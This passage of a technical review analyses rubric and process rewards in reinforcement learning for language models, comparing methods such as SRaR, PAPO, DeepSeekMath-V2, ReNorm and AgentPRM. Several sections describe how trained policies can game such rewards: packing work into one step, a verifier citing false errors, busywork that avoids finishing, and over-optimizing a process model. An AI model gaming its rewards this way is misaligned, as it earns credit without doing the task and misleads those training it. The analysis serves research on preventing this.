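The *faithful reasoning rate* is the share of responses with a right answer and no wrong steps. On AIME 2025, it was 34.5 per cent for RaR and 46.7 per cent for SRaR. This test used only one response per problem, so the percentages represent 10 of 29 responses and 14 of 30, and a gap of four responses could easily be due to chance.

About half of the gap comes from higher accuracy, since SRaR solved 14 problems and RaR 12. The other half comes from two RaR solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. Xie and colleagues emphasize that SRaR had no such solutions, but with only 14 correct answers, the true rate could still be almost 20 per cent. Running the step judge on the 960 responses from the looping test would give a much firmer estimate.

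### Which parts of SRaR prevent a collapse

The ablations, in which Xie and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, are more informative about stability. They all used Qwen3-8B.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SRaR | 72.53 |
| Outcome and rubric merged into one reward | 72.06 |
| SUGGEST items only | 71.39 |
| No normalization across rollouts | 56.76 |
| DAPO with step headings | 67.26 |
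| DAPO without step headings | 67.85 |

Removing the normalization was by far the most damaging change. The average score ended less than four points above the untrained model's, and the policy wrote whole solutions as one step. In one example, it put more than 4,000 tokens of reasoning under Step 1, including repeated checks and alternative approaches, before giving the right answer.

Without normalization, the raw scores go straight into the advantage. A direct solution to the example problem gets +0.27, +0.27 and +1.27 on its three steps. If the policy writes the same mathematics as one step, every token gets +1.80. Rubric items that all rollouts satisfy keep producing positive advantages, so training reinforces what the policy already does. Policies trained with PURE and ScalePRM also learned to write one-step solutions, though for different reasons.

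Merging the two rewards lowered the score by only 0.47 points, and the merged version did better than full SRaR on three of the six benchmarks. It still directed the reward to the steps with rubric scores, so it lost only the separate outcome advantage. Xie and colleagues say that keeping the two parts separate makes training more stable, but this result gives little support for that. Separate normalization made a much larger difference in Tan and colleagues' experiments, which compared it with multiplying the rewards.

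The last two rows show that the headings themselves make almost no difference. The SUGGEST-only version shows that most of SRaR's gain doesn't depend on penalties or bonuses.

Step credit itself causes the collapse in this ablation. DAPO and RaR both finished 200 training steps far above their starting accuracy without normalizing step scores. So the experiment shows how to keep step rewards from causing a collapse, but it doesn't show that they can save a run that would otherwise fail.

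### Can a policy game the rubric term?

A rollout can raise its total advantage by gaming the rubric, because training adds the rubric term to the outcome advantage. Xie and colleagues claim that it can't, because rubric scores never enter the average used to compute the outcome advantage. But leaving them out of that average only ensures that overrating one solution doesn't change the outcome advantages in the group.

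The fixed budgets limit this less than they appear to. They keep a solution's raw rubric total between −1.0 and 1.8, but normalization then removes that scale, as it does with PAPO's process scores.

Suppose the solution that restated the equations instead puts all its work under Step 1. Its raw score on that step is 1.80, while the other seven solutions score 0.27. Its rubric term is +2.65, so every token in the solution gets a total of +3.22. The five direct solutions contain the same mathematics but get +0.20, +1.21 and +1.21 on their three steps. Packing several operations into one step can therefore greatly inflate the advantage under Xie and colleagues' formula. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge that a policy could do this, but say that it would make the credit coarser without inflating the reward.

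This may not have happened, since the published solutions from the final policy have three or four steps. Nearly all rollouts also kept their headings during training, but that doesn't rule it out, because a one-step solution has a heading too. Logging the average number of steps would show whether the policy was moving towards fewer, larger steps.

Step credit can also reinforce steps in wrong solutions. When only one of eight answers is right, the wrong ones have an outcome advantage of −0.38, so any rubric term above 0.38 makes a step in a wrong solution more likely. This is intended if the step is sound, but it reinforces an error if the judge is mistaken. SRaR's problem-specific rubric items should be harder to exploit than the general scale in Tan and colleagues' collapsed run. But that run, with the same number of rollouts per training step, improved for 300 training steps before it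 collapsed. SRaR's training stopped at 200, which may have been too early to show a similar failure.

A safer design is to redistribute a rollout's advantage instead of adding to it. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use software tools. A judge decides whether the rollout passed each criterion and cites the steps responsible. A step's quality is the share of passes among the criteria for which it was cited. Steps get credit in proportion to their quality if the rollout's advantage is positive, and blame in proportion to their share of failures if it is negative.

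Suppose a rollout has an advantage of −1.73 and three equally long steps, and it passed every criterion citing the first step but failed every criterion citing the other two. The steps get 0, −2.60 and −2.60, which still average −1.73. Writing a longer step doesn't increase its total influence. No step can get the opposite sign from the rollout, so a good step in a failed attempt can avoid a penalty but can't be reinforced. DRACO's rollout advantage also comes from a rubric, so a mathematics team would have to combine the rule with an answer check to stop the judge from rewarding wrong answers.

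### Credit without numbered steps

Both SRaR policies are versions of Qwen3 with the thinking mode switched off, and the prompt imposes the step headings. Xie and colleagues haven't tested the method on reasoning without this structure. When a model thinks at length, abandons an approach and starts again, its steps don't naturally line up with those in other responses.

*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares rollouts on each criterion instead of each step number, so it doesn't need headings. If a criterion is worth a quarter of the points and six of eight responses meet it, those six each get +0.06 for it and the other two each get −0.19. CoCA then distributes this credit across tokens by adding the criterion to the policy's prompt and measuring how much the next-token prediction changes at each position. The positions that change most get the largest share, and the average credit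 over the response stays the same.

This avoids comparing unrelated steps, and packing work under one heading brings no advantage. It relies on the assumption that the criterion changes the predictions most where the text is relevant to it. On seven medicine and science benchmarks, CoCA improved on ordinary rubric training by 4.2 per cent on average. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it on mathematical derivations.

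They also tried a more direct way of giving feedback on every token, training the policy to imitate the predictions it makes when shown the rubric. This lowered average performance from 55.3 per cent before training to 50.4, while ordinary rubric training raised it to 60.3. They attribute the drop to an imitation target that does not depend on which criteria the response met.

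## Tasks with many turns or no checkable answer

PAPO and LongTraceRL can withhold credit from wrong answers because a program checks each answer. Such a program cannot check a written proof by its final answer, because the problem already states the conclusion. Nor can it check a revised paragraph by matching it to a reference, because two good revisions may share few words. An *agent*, a model that acts over many turns, often produces a checkable result, but that result may come only after fifty tool calls, and each step is a search or a command instead of a line of algebra. Training on these tasks needs another way to stop the policy from earning points for work that merely looks good to a judge.

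### Proofs and a check on the grader

DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) trains a verifier to grade proofs and a generator to write them. The verifier scores each proof 1, 0.5 or 0, a three-level scale that Tan and colleagues later adapted.

Human experts provided the first standard by grading proofs that a model wrote for competition problems. The verifier writes a critique and a score, and its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's. Because this reward doesn't depend on the critique, the verifier can score a proof 0 when the experts did, report an error in a correct line, and still receive full reward.

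DeepSeek closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the errors in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. Training multiplies the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced these quality ratings, so the gain may partly reflect critiques that suit this checker.

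The generator writes a proof and then assesses it on the same scale. The proof's score counts for 0.76 of the reward and the accuracy of the self-assessment for 0.24. If the criticisms in the self-assessment are genuine, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Reporting a flaw in the self-assessment always earns more reward than hiding it, but a better proof earns even more. The self-assessment also provides a signal when every proof in a group is worthless, because rollouts that correctly report the failure earn more than those that don't.

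A fixed verifier would eventually miss mistakes, because they become subtler as the generator improves. DeepSeek therefore has the verifier grade each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check the critiques. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques that give the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If it confirms no flaws, the label is 1. DeepSeek sends unclear cases to experts or discards them. The verifier trains on the new labels, and the next generator starts from the improved verifier. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

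Repeated grading works well for errors that the verifier detects some of the time. If it detects a flaw in 20 per cent of independent passes, all sixteen passes will miss the flaw less than 3 per cent of the time. But if it can't detect the flaw at all, more passes don't help, and the proof enters the training data with a label of 1. Here, expert grades replace the answer check at the start, and agreement among repeated checks replaces it later. Agreement is the weaker replacement because the checks can all miss the same flaw.

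DeepSeek's finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation at test time to generate many candidate proofs, verify them repeatedly and revise them over several rounds. These results show that a rubric can supply nearly the whole reward for a very capable prover. DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run with a fixed verifier, so it's unclear how much of the stability came from retraining the verifier.

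### A rubric that only rejects

Open-ended writing is harder to grade than a proof because there is no agreed standard for a complete answer. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a rubric to decide which groups of rollouts to train on, but does not include it in the reward.

Their reward comes from a human-written reference answer. The program replaces a rollout's answer with the reference, keeps the reasoning before it, and measures the probability the model assigns to each reference token. Reasoning that leads towards the reference should make these tokens more probable. Most tokens are about equally probable after any reasoning, so the method gives more weight to tokens whose probability varies between rollouts. The extra weight is modest. At the strongest setting in the main runs, a token whose probability has a standard deviation of 0.3 gets about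 1.8 times the weight of one whose probability never varies.

For each task, the model also writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria, which the reference answer must satisfy. A group of sixteen rollouts has to pass two tests:

- At least one rollout satisfies each criterion.
- Each of the four rollouts with the highest reward satisfies at least 60 per cent of the criteria.

If the group fails either test, the program skips it for that update and returns to the task later in training. The criteria apply only to final answers, so the gate isn't itself process supervision. The reward for the reasoning comes from the reference.

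Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to revise paragraphs of scientific papers in response to reviewers' comments and, separately, to answer medical questions. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

| Training | Paragraph revision (%) | Medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric reward only | 55.9 | 53.4 |
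| Reference reward only | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Both rewards, equally weighted | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| Reference reward with rubric gate | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| Gate plus a filter for informative tasks | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Adding the rubric and reference rewards together worked worse than using either alone. On paragraph revision, the policy also collapsed into returning the text unrevised. The reference reward can produce the same collapse by itself, so the rubric didn't cause it. If the policy hasn't found useful edits, leaving the paragraph unchanged keeps the reference fairly predictable.

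Adding a rubric score to the reward doesn't necessarily help, because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group. Suppose all sixteen rollouts return the original paragraph and each gets a rubric score of 0.2. With equal weights, the total reward is 0.1 plus half the reference reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of a half, so the advantages are the same as they would have been without a rubric. A score inside the reward can affect how the rollouts in a group rank against each other, but it can't lower all their advantages when every rollout is bad. The gate can discard the whole group because it compares the rollouts with a fixed standard.

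The paper overstates how cleanly its experiment isolates the difference between using rubric judgments as a reward and using them as a gate. It calls the judgments identical, but the reward version uses graded criteria written by GPT-5 and scored by GPT-4o, while the gate uses yes-or-no criteria from the policy's own starting model. It also compares the reward version's score of 54.6 with the full system's 63.7, and the full system includes the task filter. If the reward version had no such filter, the fairer comparison is with 61.6, the gate's score without the filter.

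The policy learned to meet the criteria even though meeting them never earned it any points. On new paragraph-revision tasks, the share of criteria it met rose from 46.2 to 81.4 per cent. The gate rejected 19.6 per cent of groups on this task over the whole run, and rejections became rarer during training.

The gate alone didn't keep long runs stable. Training on the full datasets led to collapse, so Xu and colleagues kept only 16 to 18 per cent of the tasks in these two datasets, mostly those where the reasoning made a large difference to the reference's probability. The method also depends on the reference. When they replaced the human references for paragraph revision with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the preference rate fell from 63.7 to 57.4 per cent.

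RuscaRL, from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses rubrics as hints by including some of the criteria for a good response in the training prompt. Rollouts in the same group get different shares of the criteria, which makes the responses more varied. The hints gradually disappear so that the policy learns to manage without them. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 23.6 to 50.3 on a 500-question part of HealthBench. The reward is still a judge's rubric score throughout, so the fading hints help the policy find good responses but don't protect it from reward hacking.

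### Search agents and the sign of the reward

A search agent's final answer may be easy to check even when its individual searches aren't. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions using a search engine over Wikipedia. "Non-verifiable" in the title refers to the steps. The outcome reward requires an exact match with the stored answer.

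Each step consists of some reasoning, a query and the results that come back. A trained PRM picks the relevant items from a list of general principles, such as correctness and relevance, and scores the step on each. Dividing the points earned by the maximum gives a process score between 0 and 1. The method, called ReNorm, then computes

*step reward = process score + outcome reward − 1*

A good search that the judge scores at 0.9 gets +0.9 if the final answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. A poor search scored at 0.3 gets +0.3 or −0.7. The reward is therefore positive only when the answer is right, and the judge's score sets its size. Subtracting 1 from the sum of the judge's score and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is a simplification that assumes each averages about a half.

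This gives failed attempts no positive rewards, but steps within them can still have positive advantages, so Xu, Li and colleagues are only partly right that failed attempts get no positive credit. PPO, the algorithm they use, calculates advantages by subtracting the predicted future reward from the reward actually received. If the prediction is −0.6 for the last search before a wrong answer and the rewards add up to −0.1, the advantage is positive and PPO makes that search more likely.

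The ablation used the 3-billion-parameter policy and three question-answering benchmarks. The first row is Search-R1, an earlier method without process rewards, and its average covers the same three benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only (Search-R1) | 42.9 |
| Outcome plus raw process scores at each step | 38.4 |
| Process scores rescaled to match the outcome reward | 43.6 |
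| Process scores summed and added to the outcome | 44.6 |
| ReNorm | 49.1 |
| Judge without the list of principles | 35.5 |

Training with raw process scores produced a worse policy than answer-only training, but adding ReNorm made the policy clearly better. Removing the principles lowered the score by 13.6 points, so they mattered even more than the normalization. Across all seven benchmarks, the larger 7-billion-parameter policy reached 40.0 per cent, a small gain over the 38.1 per cent of the best outcome-only method.

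The training curves are unusually favourable to process rewards. Training reward fluctuated or collapsed within 300 steps for Search-R1 and for the runs with general-purpose judges, while ReNorm's rose steadily. But the curves show training reward on one dataset, not accuracy on held-out questions.

The PRM was not very accurate. On about 2,000 test examples with right-or-wrong step labels, it got 61.3 per cent right, compared with 59.0 for the Qwen3-8B model it was built from and 50 for chance. Its main advantage may have been that it almost always returned a score in the required format. The general-purpose judges did so only 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and a missing score can look like a bad step. One of these judges, with 235 billion parameters, often answered the question itself instead of grading the search.

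ReNorm leaves the policy an incentive to make extra searches, a problem Cheng and colleagues warned about. PPO adds up later rewards, so five decent searches before a right answer can earn more total reward than one search. The policy didn't exploit this. The number of valid searches rose at first, then settled at one per question, which suited the dataset. We don't know whether the policy would also avoid unnecessary steps on tasks that need dozens of them.

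### A process model with too little data

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, studied longer episodes in ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks. For example, the agent may have to find a mug, heat it and put it in a cabinet, using at most 30 typed commands such as "go to shelf 1". His method, AgentPRM, needs no rubric. It runs the policy many times and labels each action with the average result of the rollouts that took it in the same situation. A PRM learns to predict these labels, much as in *Math-Shepherd*.

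The policy then writes pairs of possible actions, and training makes the one with the higher PRM score more likely. After a few hundred steps, Choudhury collects new rollouts, trains a new PRM and repeats the process. Over three rounds, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 per cent to 73.9, 85.8 and then 88.1 per cent. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy learned all it could from the current PRM.

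In one run with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, success peaked at 82 per cent and began falling towards 70 after 400 steps, while the process reward kept rising. Choudhury also trained separate PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy started exploiting one of them. But all their scores kept rising, so comparing them did not reveal the exploitation.

The intended comparison is with a process reward model (PRM) trained on 70,000 rollouts, on the theory that a PRM trained on more data has fewer errors to exploit. This is plausible, but the evidence is incomplete. The plot of process reward against success covers only the smaller dataset. The results for the larger one, which come from a comparison of two ways of training the PRM, include success but not the matching process reward.

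A second experiment also points to noisy labels. With 10,000 rollouts, one policy's success rate fell from 64 to 32 per cent before recovering. Choudhury then mixed the PRM's training labels equally with estimates of how much each action would help an older policy that succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Training became much steadier, and the success rate reached 82 per cent. Those estimates came from 70,000 rollouts, so the fix also used more data. AgentPRM's labels come from real successes and failures, so a process reward can be over-optimized even without a vague rubric or a judge that is easily fooled.

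### Fading the process reward

The clearest case for removing process rewards partway through training comes from agents that edit film trailers. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from films it hadn't seen. Each task was to choose shots, put them in order, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions. Finishing the sound and transitions, which the paper calls Fine Cut, took the untrained model an average of 87 of the 100 turns allowed.

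The outcome reward depends on the finished work. A program scores the choice and order of shots, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helps to judge the other two tasks. A smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grades each turn three times:

- +1 for finding relevant new information, confirming a correction or making a useful edit
- 0 for routine work, such as saving a file
- −1 for errors, false claims of having checked something, or persistent repetition

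The program compares a turn's average grade with the grades of other rollouts at the same turn number, as SRaR does with numbered steps. It multiplies the result by a process weight, initially 0.5, and adds it to the outcome advantage. The weight stayed at 0.5 throughout one run, but in another it began to fall after update 20, reached about 0.06 by update 25 and was zero from update 30.

| Training | Fine Cut score | Score on all tasks | Turns per rollout | Rollouts cut off by a limit (%) |
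|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1 |
| Faded process weight | 0.293 | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent went on inspecting footage and calling tools, and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. On shot selection, it scored 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657.

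The grading rules may have encouraged this. Suppose that at turn 40, three rollouts find something new and get +1, while a fourth saves its finished answer and gets 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the process term is +0.25 for each rollout that continues and −0.75 for the one that finishes. If the outcome advantages are small, training discourages finishing. Zhao and colleagues suggest more generally that the policy overused behaviour that had helped it earlier.

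Fading the weight kept much of that behaviour and avoided most of the damage. The policy still looked at more images than the outcome-only policy, 130 per rollout compared with 84, and wrote longer reasoning. The process grades therefore also changed the policy's private reasoning, which the judge never saw.

The benefit was mostly limited to Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the average was 0.568 with fading and 0.559 with outcome rewards alone. Fine Cut may have gained more because its rollouts mixed good and bad turns, which an outcome reward doesn't distinguish. The judge rated 17 per cent of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns positive and 36 per cent negative. On the other tasks, it rated at most 12 per cent negative.

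The schedule needs testing in other settings because Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, and they trained with one random seed. Testing each task four times reduces noise in the scores but can't show whether another training run would peak at the same point.

### Keep, gate or fade?

These studies support three different ways of using the rubric signal. ReNorm keeps it in the reward throughout training, Direct Reasoning Optimization never includes it in the reward, and the video-editing study includes it early in training and then removes it.

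The number of turns may partly explain the disagreement. ReNorm's policy soon needed only one search per question, which left little room for busywork, while the editing agent had up to 100 turns and a judge that rewarded new observations. The two methods also treat failed attempts differently. The editing agent's process term can make a turn in a failed edit more likely, just as SRaR's rubric term can make a step in a wrong solution more likely. ReNorm gives every step before a wrong answer a reward of zero or less, although PPO's baseline can soften this.

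Fading out the process reward is possible only if a reliable reward remains afterwards. The editing agent still has its outcome score, and an ALFWorld agent can be rewarded for completing the task. For proofs, fading the verifier to zero would leave no reward. DeepSeek instead keeps improving the verifier, and Choudhury similarly retrains his PRM each round. Fading and retraining both treat a process model as useful for a limited time, but retraining takes much more work than lowering a weight.

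A gate's effect can fade without a schedule, because the gate rejects fewer groups as the policy learns to meet the criteria. The policy also gains less from a generous judge, since meeting extra criteria adds no reward once the group has passed. However, a gate can't identify which turn in a long episode was useful, and that information seemed to help on Fine Cut.

None of these studies compares keeping, gating and fading the process reward on the same task, but the editing tasks would suit such a test. One run could use ReNorm's rule, and another could give process credit only to rollouts that deliver a valid edit, both with a constant weight for all 50 updates. If either stayed stable, the original run's problem would have come less from keeping the process reward than from rewarding turns that led to no finished edit.

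## Testing whether the rubric made training stable

A training run that ends well with a rubric might also have ended well without one, given a different random seed or the computing time that the judge used. To claim that the rubric stabilized training, a team needs a comparable run that failed without one, and further runs to identify which part of the change prevented the failure.

### A test plan

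The test mainly compares two runs that train the same policy on the same problems, with the same prompt, batch size, learning rate, length limit and answer checker. Only one run adds the rubric's part of the advantage. The team should define failure beforehand, for instance as a drop of three points from the peak that lasts 200 steps, because it is easy to find a definition afterwards that favours the rubric.

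The baseline has to run until it fails. In Tan and colleagues' main experiment, GRPO with outcome rewards peaked at step 750, so a comparison that stopped at step 500 would have missed the decline. Short runs can also make an unstable method look stable. Rahman and colleagues tried rewarding agreement with the consensus of sixteen solutions to a problem instead of with the known answer. At first this worked about as well as checking against the known answer, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

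If the baseline shows no sign of failing within the budget, the team can try to make it fail by training on fewer or easier problems, which produces unanimous groups sooner. Without a failure, the team can only compare accuracy.

Testing stability requires several seeds, and more are needed to rule out frequent collapse than to compare average accuracy. Over three seeds, the OlympiadBench results in Tan and colleagues' main 7-billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points with outcome rewards and 0.7 with PAPO, so a 5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But if a method collapses in 30 per cent of its runs, there is a 34 per cent chance that three runs will all avoid collapse, and a 17 per cent chance that five will. It takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

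The comparison should also account for the judge's computing time. Grading made each training step about 40 per cent longer for Jia and colleagues, so a fair baseline would include a useful way to spend that extra time. Extra steps won't help a run that is already declining, but extra rollouts might. If the policy solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, all the rollouts in a group of eight get the same result 66 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a group of eleven.

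Tan and colleagues didn't run an equal-compute comparison, but one of their ablations comes close. On OlympiadBench, PAPO with four rollouts per problem beat outcome-only GRPO with eight by only about one point. It scored about four points lower than PAPO with eight rollouts.

Finally, each run needs two accuracy figures, one for the best saved version and one for the end of training. The best figure is biased upwards because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, about 109 in a run of 1,090 steps with an evaluation every ten steps. The last evaluation is also noisy, so an average of the final five or ten is safer.

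### Random scores and length as controls

A matched pair can show that the rubric helped, but not why. To find out, Tan and colleagues did four runs that kept PAPO's formula but replaced the judge's scores with other numbers. In two runs, each correct rollout got a random score from three or five equally likely levels. The other two are the length-bonus runs described earlier. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on OlympiadBench, in per cent.

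| Signal added to the outcome reward | Peak | Step 1,090 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 45.0 | 43.0 | −2.0 |
| Rubric score (PAPO) | 50.0 | 49.7 | −0.3 |
| Random, three levels | 42.4 | 37.4 | −5.0 |
| Random, five levels | 42.9 | 38.5 | −4.4 |
| Length, among correct rollouts | 47.0 | 40.5 | −6.5 |
| Length, over all rollouts | 43.1 | 1.7 | −41.4 |

The random runs show that giving a learning signal to groups that otherwise have none is not enough to improve on GRPO. If all eight rollouts are correct and each gets one of three scores at random, the chance that all eight scores match is about 1 in 2,200, so almost every all-correct group affected the policy. Both runs still did worse than GRPO and declined faster.

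Random scores do damage because they are large compared with the outcome advantage. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct and their random scores are two 0s, two 0.5s and two 1s. After normalization, the total advantages of the correct rollouts are −0.65, +0.58 and +1.80, so training discourages the two correct solutions that scored 0. These errors average out over many groups, but they add noise to every update.

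This result also weakens signal exhaustion as an explanation for GRPO's late decline, since the random runs declined even though very few of their all-correct groups lacked a learning signal. Groups without a signal could still be harmful, and an informative score may help because it provides one where GRPO would otherwise learn nothing. A team could test this by applying the rubric only to all-correct groups in one run and only to mixed groups in another.

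A smaller ablation suggests that the size of the rubric's advantage also matters. When Tan and colleagues halved the weight of the process advantage, the share of rollouts with zero advantage hardly changed, but accuracy fell by about three points. So in this setup, a lower weight would limit the damage from the judge's mistakes but also reduce accuracy.

The length runs make it unlikely that the judge helped only by favouring long answers. When correct rollouts earned a bonus for length, accuracy peaked higher than with GRPO but ended lower. Longer answers could therefore explain some of the rubric's early gain, but not why its accuracy held up until the end.

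The judge is given a reference solution, while the outcome-only run uses only the final answer, so part of the gain may come from the reference rather than the rubric. Part may also come from the judge's own mathematical ability. Running the same judge without the written criteria, and then without the reference, would separate these effects from the rubric's.

The judge might also reward visible signs of care, since PAPO's policy learned to check its answers more often. In the comparison with human graders, the judge's average score was 0.88 for solutions with verification phrases and 0.84 for those without. The human averages were 0.86 and 0.83, so the judge had little bias towards such phrases. But those solutions came from the untrained model. A stronger test, similar to the one for length, would be a run that rewards verification phrases among correct rollouts.

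A better random control would shuffle the judge's actual scores among the correct rollouts in each group. Shuffling keeps each group's number of high and low scores the same, even where the judge gives every correct rollout a 1, and removes only the link between score and solution. Independent random scores also change how many scores are high or low. The control table also shows only one trajectory per signal and no spread between seeds, so differences of a point or two mean little.

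Rahman and colleagues replaced the entire reward with a coin flip, and accuracy stayed at its starting level of 29.67 per cent. This makes it unlikely that the policy trained with the original reward improved just because reinforcement learning made it more consistent or better at following the format.

### Stabilizers that don't grade the reasoning

A rubric also needs to be compared with simpler remedies. The popular ones address different failures, so the right comparison depends on how the baseline fails.

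The training objective in *DAPO* (2025) excludes silent groups by admitting only groups with both right and wrong answers. The program samples extra problems until the batch is full, which is called dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes two other parts of DAPO. A higher upper clipping limit lets rare tokens gain probability faster, which encourages exploration, and a length term in the reward discourages overlong responses.

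Dynamic sampling requires extra rollouts, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, DAPO used only 54.4 per cent of the solutions it generated, so its rollouts took 1.8 times as much compute as GRPO's.

Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), a method proposed by He and colleagues, keeps the unanimous groups and adds made-up rewards to them when it computes the mean and standard deviation. These virtual rewards belong to no response and only move the average away from the real rewards. If 60 per cent of groups are unanimous, the published formula adds seven virtual rewards to each unanimous group of eight. Every rollout in an all-correct group then gets an advantage of +0.77, and every rollout in an all-wrong group gets −0.77.

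This restores an update but adds no information about the reasoning, since all eight correct solutions are reinforced equally. But unlike PAPO, AVSPO can also learn from groups in which every answer is wrong.

In an ablation with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over five seeds, adding virtual rewards to all-wrong groups helped more than adding them to all-correct groups. GRPO alone scored 58.6 per cent on MATH-500. The score rose to 60.8 per cent with virtual rewards for only all-correct groups, 63.2 per cent for only all-wrong groups, and 67.2 per cent for both.

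With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, He and colleagues compared four ways of handling silent groups. Accuracy on MATH was 65.0 per cent with GRPO, 67.1 when they dropped the groups without replacing them, 68.3 with DAPO and 74.1 with AVSPO, which needed no extra rollouts. But under all four methods, accuracy on GSM8K, the easier set of word problems, fell from 86.3 per cent before training to between 65.3 and 69.7 afterwards. Something in the setup was evidently harming the model or its answer format, so the ranking may not hold in a run without that problem. Training also lasted only 500 steps, which is too short to test for a late decline like the one Tan and colleagues saw.

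GSPO and CISPO deal with erratic updates. GRPO weights and clips each token's update according to the ratio of its new probability to its old one. These ratios are especially unreliable in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small update can send the same token through different subnetworks, making its probability jump. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this can prevent GRPO from converging. An earlier fix forced the model to reuse its old routes, but this required extra memory and communication.

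GSPO instead computes one ratio for the whole response, adjusted for length. Suppose four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.7, 1.2 and 0.8. The first two are outside a 20 per cent limit, but the product of all four is 1.008, an average change of about 0.2 per cent per token, so GSPO treats the response as nearly unchanged. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weighting by the ratio but kept the limit on whole responses when training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The learning curve was almost the same, so the limit probably accounts for most of GSPO's effect.

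CISPO keeps the token ratios but caps a token's weight at the limit, whereas ordinary clipping drops the token from the update. For example, if a useful token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.14, its ratio is 1.4, and ordinary clipping drops it. With CISPO, the policy still learns from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that capping keeps every token's contribution and reduces noise, but makes the update slightly biased.

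In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps when training Qwen2.5-32B. That is evidence of faster learning, but not of stability. MiniMax still used an adapted version of CISPO for *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

Neither GSPO nor CISPO changes the reward, so neither helps with silent groups or lucky guesses.

### Adding the rubric to other optimizers

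These methods change how the policy uses an advantage, while PAPO changes the advantage itself, so a team can combine them. Tan and colleagues combined PAPO with GSPO, CISPO and SAPO (which replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one). Those runs used Qwen2.5-7B, but the DAPO pair used Qwen3-4B, so its scores aren't comparable with the others. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

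| Optimizer | OlympiadBench alone | OlympiadBench with PAPO | Gain | Six benchmarks alone | Six benchmarks with PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.3 | 51.3 | +5.0 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| GSPO | 45.6 | 48.2 | +2.6 | 41.1 | 44.3 |
| SAPO | 44.2 | 47.6 | +3.4 | 41.8 | 45.2 |
| CISPO | 46.2 | 50.3 | +4.1 | 40.3 | 44.1 |
| DAPO (Qwen3-4B) | 55.0 | 61.1 | +6.1 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

PAPO also raised accuracy on OlympiadBench by 5.9 points when added to GRPO-LEAD, which favours short correct answers and gives more weight to hard problems. In every pairing, accuracy without the rubric levelled off or fell after about step 700, while accuracy with it kept rising. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one update rule.

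Used alone, GSPO, SAPO and CISPO did no better than GRPO on OlympiadBench. GSPO's result isn't surprising, because Qwen2.5-7B sends every token through the whole network and so doesn't have the routing problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a rubric compares with GSPO on the models where GSPO was most needed.

The DAPO result needs similar caution. Tan and colleagues list the higher clipping limit and the length penalty among its settings, but not dynamic sampling. If their run kept its unanimous groups, the 6.1-point gain doesn't show that a rubric still helps after dynamic sampling has removed such groups. The earlier argument that this gain counts against signal exhaustion would also be much weaker.

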